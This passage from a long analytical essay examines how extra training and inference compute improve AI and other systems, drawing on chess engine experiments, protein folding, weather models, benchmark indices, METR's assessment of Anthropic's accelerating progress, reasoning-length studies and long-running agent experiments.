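| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 2 million against 1 million | 93 | 57% | 4.1 |
| 4 million against 2 million | 79 | 61% | 3.6 |
| 8 million against 4 million | 78 | 64% | 4.1 |

The first doubling multiplied the odds by 5.7, an elasticity of about 2.5, and the last multiplied them by 1.6, an elasticity of about 0.65. Returns are less than proportionate once a doubling adds less than 120 points, which happened at around half a million positions per move. Returns for the same program playing the same game therefore went from much better than proportionate to much worse as compute increased.

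A second experiment, fastgm's *Doubling of time control*, gave the program Komodo 9.3 twice as much time as its opponent in matches of 3,000 games. The first doubling added 144 points. The eighth added 51, and by then the time per move had risen from 0.2 seconds to 50 seconds.

Komodo's search records help explain the decline. Each doubling let the program search between about 1.7 and 2 turns further ahead, and this barely changed over the experiment. But each extra turn added more than 70 rating points at first and fewer than 30 by the end. If that benefit had stayed constant, the rating would have risen by about the same amount with every doubling, which is the logarithmic pattern that tree search often produces.

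### Draws or diminishing returns?

Part of the decline comes from draws. Since a draw counts as half a win, two programs that usually draw will have similar ratings even if one almost never loses. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most chess experts believe, two perfect players would have equal ratings no matter how much more compute one used.

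In Laskos's results, the copy with more compute won 11 games for every loss at the lowest search level. This ratio, which excludes draws, had fallen to 4.7 by 128,000 positions, so draws alone don't explain the early decline in the rating gain. After that, the ratio stayed between 3.6 and 5.4 while the share of draws rose from 43% to 64%. Draws therefore seem to account for most of the later decline in the rating gain, from 136 points to 78. The evidence is weak, though, because the last match included only 70 losses. Laskos tried curves in which the ratio kept falling and curves in which it levelled off, and could not tell which was right.

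Stockfish's developers note that chess openings with a clear advantage for one side produce fewer draws and larger rating differences. Testers can therefore change the measured benefit of compute by choosing different starting positions, even when the program's search is the same.

Hex is a useful comparison because it can't end in a draw. Jones gave trained networks more and more search and found that each network's rating rose and then levelled off, following an S-curve. Something similar may happen in chess. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that one Leela Chess Zero network gained only 1 to 7 Elo points per doubling beyond 400,000 positions per move. One likely reason is that a program that misjudges a certain kind of position can keep misjudging it however many such positions it examines. In that case the program's limits flatten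 the curve, and a better program could still improve.

Estimates of a perfect chess player's rating differ by more than 1,000 points, so the experiments behind them can't show how close programs are to that ceiling. Laskos extrapolated to about 4,870, some 1,700 points above Houdini at tournament speed. A contributor to *Elo Increase per Doubling* got about 4,210 but described the exercise as "just for fun", partly because a single rating can't capture every aspect of chess skill. Another estimate, in *Doubling of time control*, is that Komodo would draw every game against itself by a rating of 3,700 to 3,800.

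### New methods and new curves

The chess record from 1957 to 2019 is close to a straight line, even though the returns for a single program shrink quickly. Jones's training experiments with Hex suggest an explanation. Each network's rating rose and then levelled off as training continued. But the best rating available at each level of compute, across networks of different sizes, kept rising by about 500 points per tenfold increase until it reached perfect play. That straight line was made up of pieces of the different networks' curves. Chess developers may have produced a similar line over six decades by replacing old methods as their returns declined.

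A new method can shift the whole curve of performance against compute, so that the same performance takes less compute, or it can make the curve steeper, so that each further increase in compute improves performance more. The change in how chess programs judge positions is a clear example of a shift.

Stockfish used to evaluate positions with hand-written formulas. Version 12 added a small neural network and was about 130 Elo points stronger than version 11, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers). Pohl (2025) later compared neural and hand-written evaluation in more recent versions and found a difference of nearly 300 points. At the historical rate of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would have needed about 17 times as much compute to gain that many points without changing the method. Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written formulas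 completely in version 16.1. They say that Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality.

Modern programs still seem to get diminishing returns from search, and none of this shows that the curve has become steeper. When Pohl gave Torch 3, another leading program, 30% more time, it gained 20 points, or about 50 per doubling. Houdini gained more than that per doubling in each of Laskos's matches, though the conditions differed too much for a close comparison.

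Protein folding changed much more. Thompson and colleagues read around 200 papers from the CASP competitions and found usable compute figures for only five systems. Two of the five were versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network system, and they had to estimate the first version's compute from a similar system. Thompson told MIT News that the growth in compute predicts AlphaFold's improvements well. But because AlphaFold supplies two of the five data points, a line fitted to them is bound to pass fairly close to its results.

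The paper's appendix contains a better test of compute alone. Rosetta@home, a project that borrows time on tens of thousands of computers, used the same method to generate more and more candidate shapes for each protein. For the hardest proteins, the gain from ten times the compute was about 0.3 points out of 100 according to the paper's table, but 3% according to its text. Both figures are well below the 6.7 points in the historical record.

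AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins in the 2020 competition. Rosetta's scores start at about 32. Even if each tenfold increase in compute added 3 points, closing that gap would take about 10^18 times the compute. The two systems worked on different proteins, so the exact number means little, but no realistic amount of hardware would have brought Rosetta to AlphaFold 2's level.

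AlphaFold still needed a great deal of compute for training, and might not have been possible on the machines of 20 years earlier. It also needed training data, in the form of roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. The historical gain of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute therefore reflects the combined effects of more compute, a new method and the data that made the method work. A laboratory that had kept Rosetta and bought ten times as many computers would have gained far less.

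In weather forecasting, more compute has usually brought more accuracy, but new methods can produce more accurate forecasts with less compute per forecast. Conventional models use a supercomputer to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture will move. Learned models predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. In Google DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than the leading European physical model on about 90% of the measures compared. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model alongside its physical one in 2025, and says the learned model uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

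Some of the computation has moved from forecasting to training. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 chips, but this training happens once and serves every later forecast. It also used 39 years of reconstructed weather, which the European centre had produced by combining old measurements with a physical model. GraphCast's forecasts take little compute themselves, but they depend on decades of data that took a lot of compute to produce. They also start from the same imperfect measurements as conventional forecasts, so chaos still limits how far ahead they can be accurate. Even so, some of the best results now use far less compute per forecast than the old relationship between compute and accuracy would predict.

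## Whether training compute lifts all tasks together

Each system in those five fields did one job, whereas a single training run gives a language model many abilities. If extra training compute raised them all together, a forecaster could use one curve for them all. With a separate curve for each ability, progress in software would be a poor guide to progress in nursing.

### One number for each model

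Models' scores on different tests tend to move together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this pattern to put 179 models on a single scale, based on 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark can't compare models over a long period. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, while the best recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

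Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(capability − difficulty))).

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, α. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Scores follow the same S-curve as in the simple single-task model, with capability in place of the logarithm of compute, so equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. The fit doesn't use models' release dates or training compute.

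The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI applies the same method to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

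On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. That is 13 to 16 ECI points, depending on which of the two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. Epoch AI puts the recent rate at about 15 points a year, while the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If compute accounted for all of this improvement, ten times the compute would add about 21 points.

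These returns are logarithmic, but equal steps on the index can represent large practical gains. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units makes the horizon 7.6 times as long. For a fivefold increase in compute, that is a more than proportionate gain, with an elasticity of about 1.3, though this again attributes the whole gain to compute, including any part due to other improvements.

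One number per model explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different skills.

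But a common factor doesn't show that compute is the cause. Newer models are usually trained with more compute, but also with better data, better methods and more practice on tasks that resemble the tests. Any of these could raise many scores at once. People also tend to write benchmarks for skills they expect models to improve at.

More direct evidence comes from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Compute that lowers the loss should therefore improve abilities in a regular way. But this holds only if the training data stays the same, because the data affects which abilities come with a given loss.

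### Tasks that respond differently

The results look much less regular for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested small language models in 2024. They found that performance followed a smooth curve on only 18 of the tasks (39%) as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse as the models got better at predicting text.

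Some of this irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project, whose models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. One difference between the two setups was the number of answer choices. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed no trend in the second project because the models were too similar in loss, but the trend was clearer across a wider range of models.

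More compute may still help with the other 61% of tasks. Gadre's largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tasks where performance stayed flat may have been too hard for models of that size. Much larger models now do very well on several of these tests. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the tasks where performance got worse.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than chance (25%), according to data from Epoch AI. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. At that rate, a score of 85% would take about 10^29 FLOP, far more than any developer had used by 2025. Yet reasoning models were already close to the top of the test by then, because better training and longer reasoning had raised the scores that models could reach with a given amount of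 training compute.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks with some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and fitted an S-curve relating that time to the models' success rates. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the same slope as in its own software tests, so each result is rough.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
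|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | about the same |
| Tesla's self-driving system | METR used a different measure | about 20 months |

All of these domains improved roughly exponentially, but at different rates. A horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in five years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only eightfold. Tesla's system has its own training and hardware, so its slower progress doesn't show how driving would respond to a language model's compute. METR gave no horizon for questions about videos because the length of the video hardly affected success.

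The software horizon has since grown considerably. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 to over 20 hours. METR still describes horizons as differing by orders of magnitude between domains. None of these measurements covers much of management or nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

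Protein models are a clearer case of one ability improving while another stops improving. They learn from the amino acid sequences of natural proteins, much as language models learn from text. Researchers use them to predict fitness, which is how well a changed version of a protein does its job in a laboratory test. ProteinGym, a benchmark published in 2023, compares these predictions with the results of more than 200 sets of experiments.

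Meta's ESM-2 protein models, released in 2022, range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. On ProteinGym, the average correlation between predicted and measured fitness rises from about 0.23 for the smallest model to 0.41 at 650 million parameters, then falls slightly to 0.40 for the largest. Over the same range, the models' predictions of protein shape keep improving. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel suggest in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (2024) that fitness prediction declines because a model that is too confident in the natural sequence gets worse at telling harmful changes from useful ones.

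Later models improved fitness prediction mainly by using more kinds of information. ProSST, a 2024 model with 110 million parameters, also uses the protein's three-dimensional structure and reaches a correlation of about 0.51. It does better than the largest ESM-2 model, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Persuasion is another ability that improves slowly with size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them in a randomised experiment with 25,982 people. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic, size no longer had a statistically clear effect. The leading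 models already wrote coherent, on-topic messages almost every time, which left little room for further gains from size.

That result was about single written messages. Later in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published a study of conversations between 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. Ten times the compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the change in people's opinions. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and two versions of GPT-4o released months apart differed by about 3.5 points. Models could therefore still become more persuasive, but the method of training mattered more than size.

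### How separate curves make a steady average

Average performance can rise steadily even if each task improves mainly within its own range of compute. Suppose five tasks follow the simple model with k = 1, so that doubling compute doubles the odds of success. Each task needs ten times as much compute as the one before to reach a 50% success rate. The tasks and difficulties in this table are invented.

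| Task | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a common fact | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Solve a school arithmetic problem | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Answer a graduate science question | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Fix a bug in a large program | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Prove a new theorem | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| **Average** | **12%** | **30%** | **50%** | **70%** | **88%** |

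The average score across tasks rises by 18 to 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, but no single task improves that steadily. Between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, success at fixing bugs rises by 41 points, while recall of common facts rises by less than one. Someone who tested only one of these tasks would conclude either that progress had suddenly sped up or that compute had stopped helping.

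The average rises steadily because ten times the compute moves each task to where the next easier one was, which adds about one solved task out of five, or 20 points. More generally, if each of n tasks takes 10^s times the compute of the one before, the average rises by about 1/(ns) per tenfold increase in compute. This rate doesn't depend on k, as long as many tasks lie on both sides of the current level and their ranges overlap. The slope of the average then comes from how the tests are spaced in difficulty, and is a poor guide to how strongly any one task responds.

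Tasks can share a common factor and still respond separately to compute. In the example, one number for each model, the logarithm of its compute, predicts all 25 scores exactly, even though the tasks improve at different times. This could also explain an earlier result from Gadre and colleagues, who predicted the average error on a selected group of tasks using a twentieth of the compute needed to train the model in question, although many individual tasks were irregular.

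An average can also rise steadily when one task doesn't improve at all. If the sixth task is guessing coin tosses, its score stays at 50%, but the overall average still rises by 15 to 17 points per tenfold increase in compute. A steadily rising average is therefore weak evidence that compute helps with every task in it.

The steady rise also depends on a supply of harder tasks. If there are no tasks beyond the five in the table, the average rises by another 10 points at 10^27 FLOP and by only 2 at 10^28. Epoch AI can keep its index from flattening by adding harder benchmarks, but an employer with a fixed set of tasks would see the gains end.

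Staggered curves never fall, so they can't explain protein models that get worse beyond a certain size, or the tasks on which Lourie and colleagues found that better text prediction went with lower scores. In such cases, getting better at the training objective doesn't improve performance on the task.

### How much of the gain comes from compute

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of compute. The compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8.

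Together with fivefold growth in actual compute, this makes effective compute grow about 14-fold a year. If both kinds of growth improve the index equally, actual compute accounts for about 61% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 9 of the 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that compute and training data together produced 60–95% of the gains, and new algorithms 5–40%.

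These shares could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates of software progress almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of this progress may come from better data. If so, progress could be more uneven between tasks than if it came mostly from better algorithms, because training on a better collection of programs may help with coding without helping much with medicine.

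GPT-5 is a good example of progress without more training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' original scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The best models' scores usually take about a year to rise that much.

OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning, which, as Ord argues, improves models largely by teaching them to reason for longer. Some of the gain therefore came from inference compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three measures of capability, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests machine learning on unusual problems.

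### Anthropic's faster progress

The most detailed evidence on recent progress comes from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and to about 15 staff for interviews. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

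METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and thought that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty.

This doesn't mean that training compute had stopped helping. Suppose progress used to be 15 points a year, with 9 from compute and 6 from everything else. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, or 28.5 points a year, and compute still adds 9, everything else must add 19.5, more than three times as much as before. Compute's share then falls from 60% to 32%.

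The speed-up may also be smaller than the index suggests. Infobae reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR estimated overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing it makes METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

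Public data can support a different explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that the jump in capability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos reflected an unusually large increase in training compute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but he argues that the newer unreleased models rule this out. METR saw those models and the compute figures, so its conclusion deserves more weight than a guess from public data, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

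The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano questioned how much credit AI should get for the acceleration. According to Naam's summary in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they replied that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and their analysis leaves AI's share open. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its competitors.

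One of those inputs may be compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers who produce ideas faster also need more compute to test them. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by people and AI systems. If AI makes labour 1.9 times as productive and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.42 times as fast. For progress to become 1.9 times as fast, labour productivity would have to rise to 3.2 times its original level. But if R&D compute also grows to 1.9 times its original level, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra compute is counted.

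His argument is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If a company buys more compute because AI has given it more ideas worth testing, AI is one of the reasons for the purchase. But the gain would be impossible without the chips, which matters when forecasting what happens if the supply of chips slows.

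### Algorithms that need scale

Separating the gains from algorithms and compute is even harder when a better algorithm works best with more compute. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as models get larger. A small experiment would therefore understate the Transformer's value to a large developer.

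In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how this affects measurements. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3.

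But some of that advantage may appear only at the larger scale. Suppose the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 amount of compute, and the older algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The new algorithms then multiply effective compute by only 2.5. Both calculations give the same total gain in effective compute, a factor of ten, but they attribute different shares of it to the algorithms.

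| Which change comes first | Credit to algorithms | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 3.3 times | 3 times |
| New algorithms | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Average of the two | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |

The last row uses a Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. Epoch AI used this method for its 60–95% estimate. It divides the gain fairly among the factors, but it doesn't predict what would happen if only one factor kept growing.

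Davidson asks whether AI systems could keep improving their own software if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In that case, the relevant figure is 2.5, and estimates based on 3.3 are too optimistic. He thinks the error is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, so the extra scale would not inflate the value of a new algorithm much. He asks companies to publish the data needed to check this.

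## Where longer thinking and more agents pay, and where they do not

A user can give a finished model more inference compute without changing its training, data or design. Experiments that do this therefore separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms more cleanly than comparisons between successive models do. In these experiments, extra thinking can more than double the odds of success on one task, do almost nothing on another and lower accuracy on a third.

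### Longer thinking on a single question

Most reasoning models have a setting for how long they think before answering. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several settings on 820 new problems. The problems need little specialist knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning. One adds weight limits to the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, so the textbook solution fails. Another involves a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead, although the United States had no ZIP codes until 1963.

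AI judges marked the answers, usually against about six criteria. Patel and colleagues then estimated one ability number for each combination of model and setting. They used the same kind of S-curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with a correction for how lenient each judge was. On a problem where the curve's slope is 1, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

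Going from low to high thinking multiplied the odds of success by about 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.9 for GPT-5 (gains of 0.92 and 0.62 in log-odds). The average gain across models depended on the type of problem.

| Type of problem | Gain from low to medium | Gain from medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
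| Constraints, such as a required format | 0.17 | 0.21 |

World knowledge also gained only 0.12–0.13 from medium to high. This is expected, because a model can work out a missing step in a calculation by thinking longer, but not a fact it never learned. The reason gains on spatial problems shrank so quickly is less clear.

GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, gained only 0.012 units when its thinking level was raised above "high", well within the margin of error. It still had room to improve, since even the best configuration got full marks on only about 39% of the problems. But each developer defines its own thinking levels, and they aren't fixed multiples of compute. The top setting may have added few tokens, or the extra tokens may not have helped. We also can't calculate an elasticity from these results, because the levels don't measure how much compute was added.

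The first stretch of thinking seems to help the most. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored −0.85 with thinking switched off and 0.17 at the medium setting, a larger gain than any of the low-to-high steps above. Patel and colleagues also found that the number of tokens models used grew roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty. If models stop thinking at about the right time, each equal increase in difficulty multiplies the number of tokens needed, which is the same logarithmic pattern as before.

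Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) tested models on simple questions with misleading details. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, a friend gives a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and the model must say how many fruits the person has. Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant number in their answers as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted such distractions better but tended to apply a familiar solution when a question merely looked like a well-known problem.

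In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, the models relied mainly on hours of study, a sensible guess. With more reasoning, some gave more weight to factors that had little to do with grades. Showing them a few students with known grades largely corrected this, which suggests that the models had lacked evidence to test their ideas against. Gema and colleagues chose tasks likely to cause trouble, and the models are now old, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does.

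### Worlds with unknown rules

In some tasks, thinking is not much use until a system has found out how things work. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. Some imitate growing plants or building sandcastles, and others are games of strategy. An agent first explores a world for as long as it chooses, without a goal and without being told the rules. It can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. It then moves on to a test.

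Each world has three tests. In the hidden-frame test, the agent watches a sequence with parts covered up and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options. In the change-detection test, a rule changes partway through, and the agent has to report when this first happened. In the planning test, the agent has to put part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues ranked five reasoning models from 2025 by cost per problem, from the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to the most expensive, OpenAI's o3. Average scores rose with cost in 25 of the 43 worlds but not in the other 18. On the individual tests, scores rose with cost in 16 worlds for hidden frames, 16 for planning and 14 for change detection.

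This is weak evidence about inference compute. The five models differ in size, training and developer as well as cost, and each tried each problem only once. The criterion is also unclear. Warrier and colleagues describe it as a strict rise from each model to the next, but hidden-frame and planning tests score only 0 or 1, so their scores can't rise at every step across five models. They must have used a looser rule, which is easier to meet by luck. If only one of the five models solves a task, it has a one-in-five chance of being the most expensive by luck alone.

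Comparisons within each model test this more directly. After adjusting for the difficulty of each world, there was almost no correlation between the length of o3's interactions and its scores (0.01), and a weak positive correlation for the open model Qwen3 (0.20). The other models' data did not allow a useful test.

How the agents explored seems to have mattered more. Each world's program contains rules that take effect only under certain conditions. Human players triggered 92.5% of these rules on average, and the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Four of the five models scored higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, although this may be partly because some worlds are easier both to explore and to understand. People often reset a world and repeated nearly the same actions with a small change, as an experimenter would. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

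Warrier and colleagues suggest that the 18 worlds where cost made no difference reveal limits that more resources can't overcome. Their data support a simpler explanation for many of them. These worlds tend to be either very easy or very hard, so they probably fall outside the range of difficulty where more resources change the models' scores. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, later scored 39.9% overall, compared with 27.5% for o3, and had some success in two worlds where every earlier model had failed completely. That is still far below the 90.2% that represents an engaged human player, and every model still failed in 12 worlds.

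### Agents that work for hours

An agent that can run code and measure the results gets new evidence as it works. Zheng and colleagues studied such agents on 71 long tasks in ten categories, including formal mathematics, games, scientific problems and making programs run faster. The agents had a fixed time budget, 12 hours in some categories, and received a score for each solution they tried.

Zheng and colleagues fitted the average scores with the simple model for a single task, using running time in place of compute, so the odds of success grow as running time to the power κ. Each AI model has its own starting odds and its own κ in each category. The researchers estimated both from five numbers that summarise the AI model's scores on 29 other benchmarks. Two AI models can therefore have similar early scores but diverge widely as they keep working, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in formal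 mathematics.

The researchers fitted the curves to the early part of the runs and used them to predict the rest. Their typical error was 2.3 points out of 100. Assuming that no model would improve further gave an error of 3.1 points, so the curves helped, but there wasn't much late progress to predict.

The average score across the ten categories rose from 38.3 to 44.9 while running time grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The odds rose by about 31%, which implies a κ of only 0.25 to 0.3. At that rate, doubling the running time would multiply the odds by about 1.2.

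Meanwhile, the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval between checkpoints to 48% in the last. It fell in all ten categories. The average could keep rising because each run's score is its best result so far, which can never go down, and the models that still improved made up for those that had stopped.

Some of this decline would happen even if the agents learned nothing. Suppose an agent makes random attempts at a steady rate and keeps the best one. The chance that it beats its record between hours 2 and 4 is one half, because the best attempt of the first four hours is equally likely to fall in either half. Between hours 10 and 12, the chance is one in six. The real agents' chance of finding an improvement fell less steeply, which suggests that they did better than random search. The comparison is rough, though, because many of the published scores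 are averages of several runs, so progress in any one run counts as an improvement.

The skills associated with a high final score weren't always those associated with continued progress. In systems and software engineering, models that did well on tests involving large codebases tended to finish with high scores, while models that did well on scientific reasoning were more likely to still be improving near the end. In optimisation tasks, continued improvement was associated with coding, using tools and finding information. These patterns come from only five models per category and 29 benchmarks, so some are probably due to chance. Slow late progress can also mean that a model found its improvements early. In one category, three of the four models had made at least 91% of their observed gains by 60% of the way through the time budget.

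It is useful to know when a run has stalled. Zheng and colleagues built a rule that uses the model's past benchmark scores and its progress so far to predict how much more it will gain, then stops the run if the gain doesn't seem worth continuing for. In simulations on recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lost 2.4% of the final score on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. When it saved half the time on the first benchmark, it kept 90.5% of the score, while stopping every run halfway kept 77.1%. Much of the data isn't public, so other researchers can't yet check these results.

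### Refining a plan and changing it

AI research is a useful test because an agent has to decide what to try as well as carry it out. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, within ten hours. They measured the result on GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (short programs) and the much harder AIME 2025 mathematics exam.

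Claude Opus 4.6 working alone raised the small model's score from 11% to 65% on GSM8K and from 5% to 32% on HumanEval. When Claude also had a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second AI agent to diagnose problems, the scores rose to 77% and 63%, but the work used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens. According to Lim and colleagues, each additional point took 3.7 million tokens on GSM8K and 0.9 million on HumanEval.

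On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On HumanEval, the first half added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8.

Using about 14 million extra tokens on AIME solved one more problem, which could easily have been luck. Lim and colleagues conclude that extra compute reaches a ceiling on harder tasks, but this result doesn't show that compute is much less productive on AIME than on GSM8K. AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The gain therefore took about 4.2 million tokens per point, which is close to the rate for GSM8K.

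The results don't isolate the effect of compute, because the extra tokens came with extra tools. Removing only the diagnosing agent lowered the HumanEval score by 20 points. Each setting was also run only three times.

The evidence about how the agents used their time is stronger. In 1,338 earlier runs by several agents, only 2.1% of changes from one training run to the next involved a new strategy, such as a different training method or source of data. The rest adjusted details of the existing plan. In the new experiments, the main agent accepted all 22 of the diagnosing agent's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions for a different strategy.

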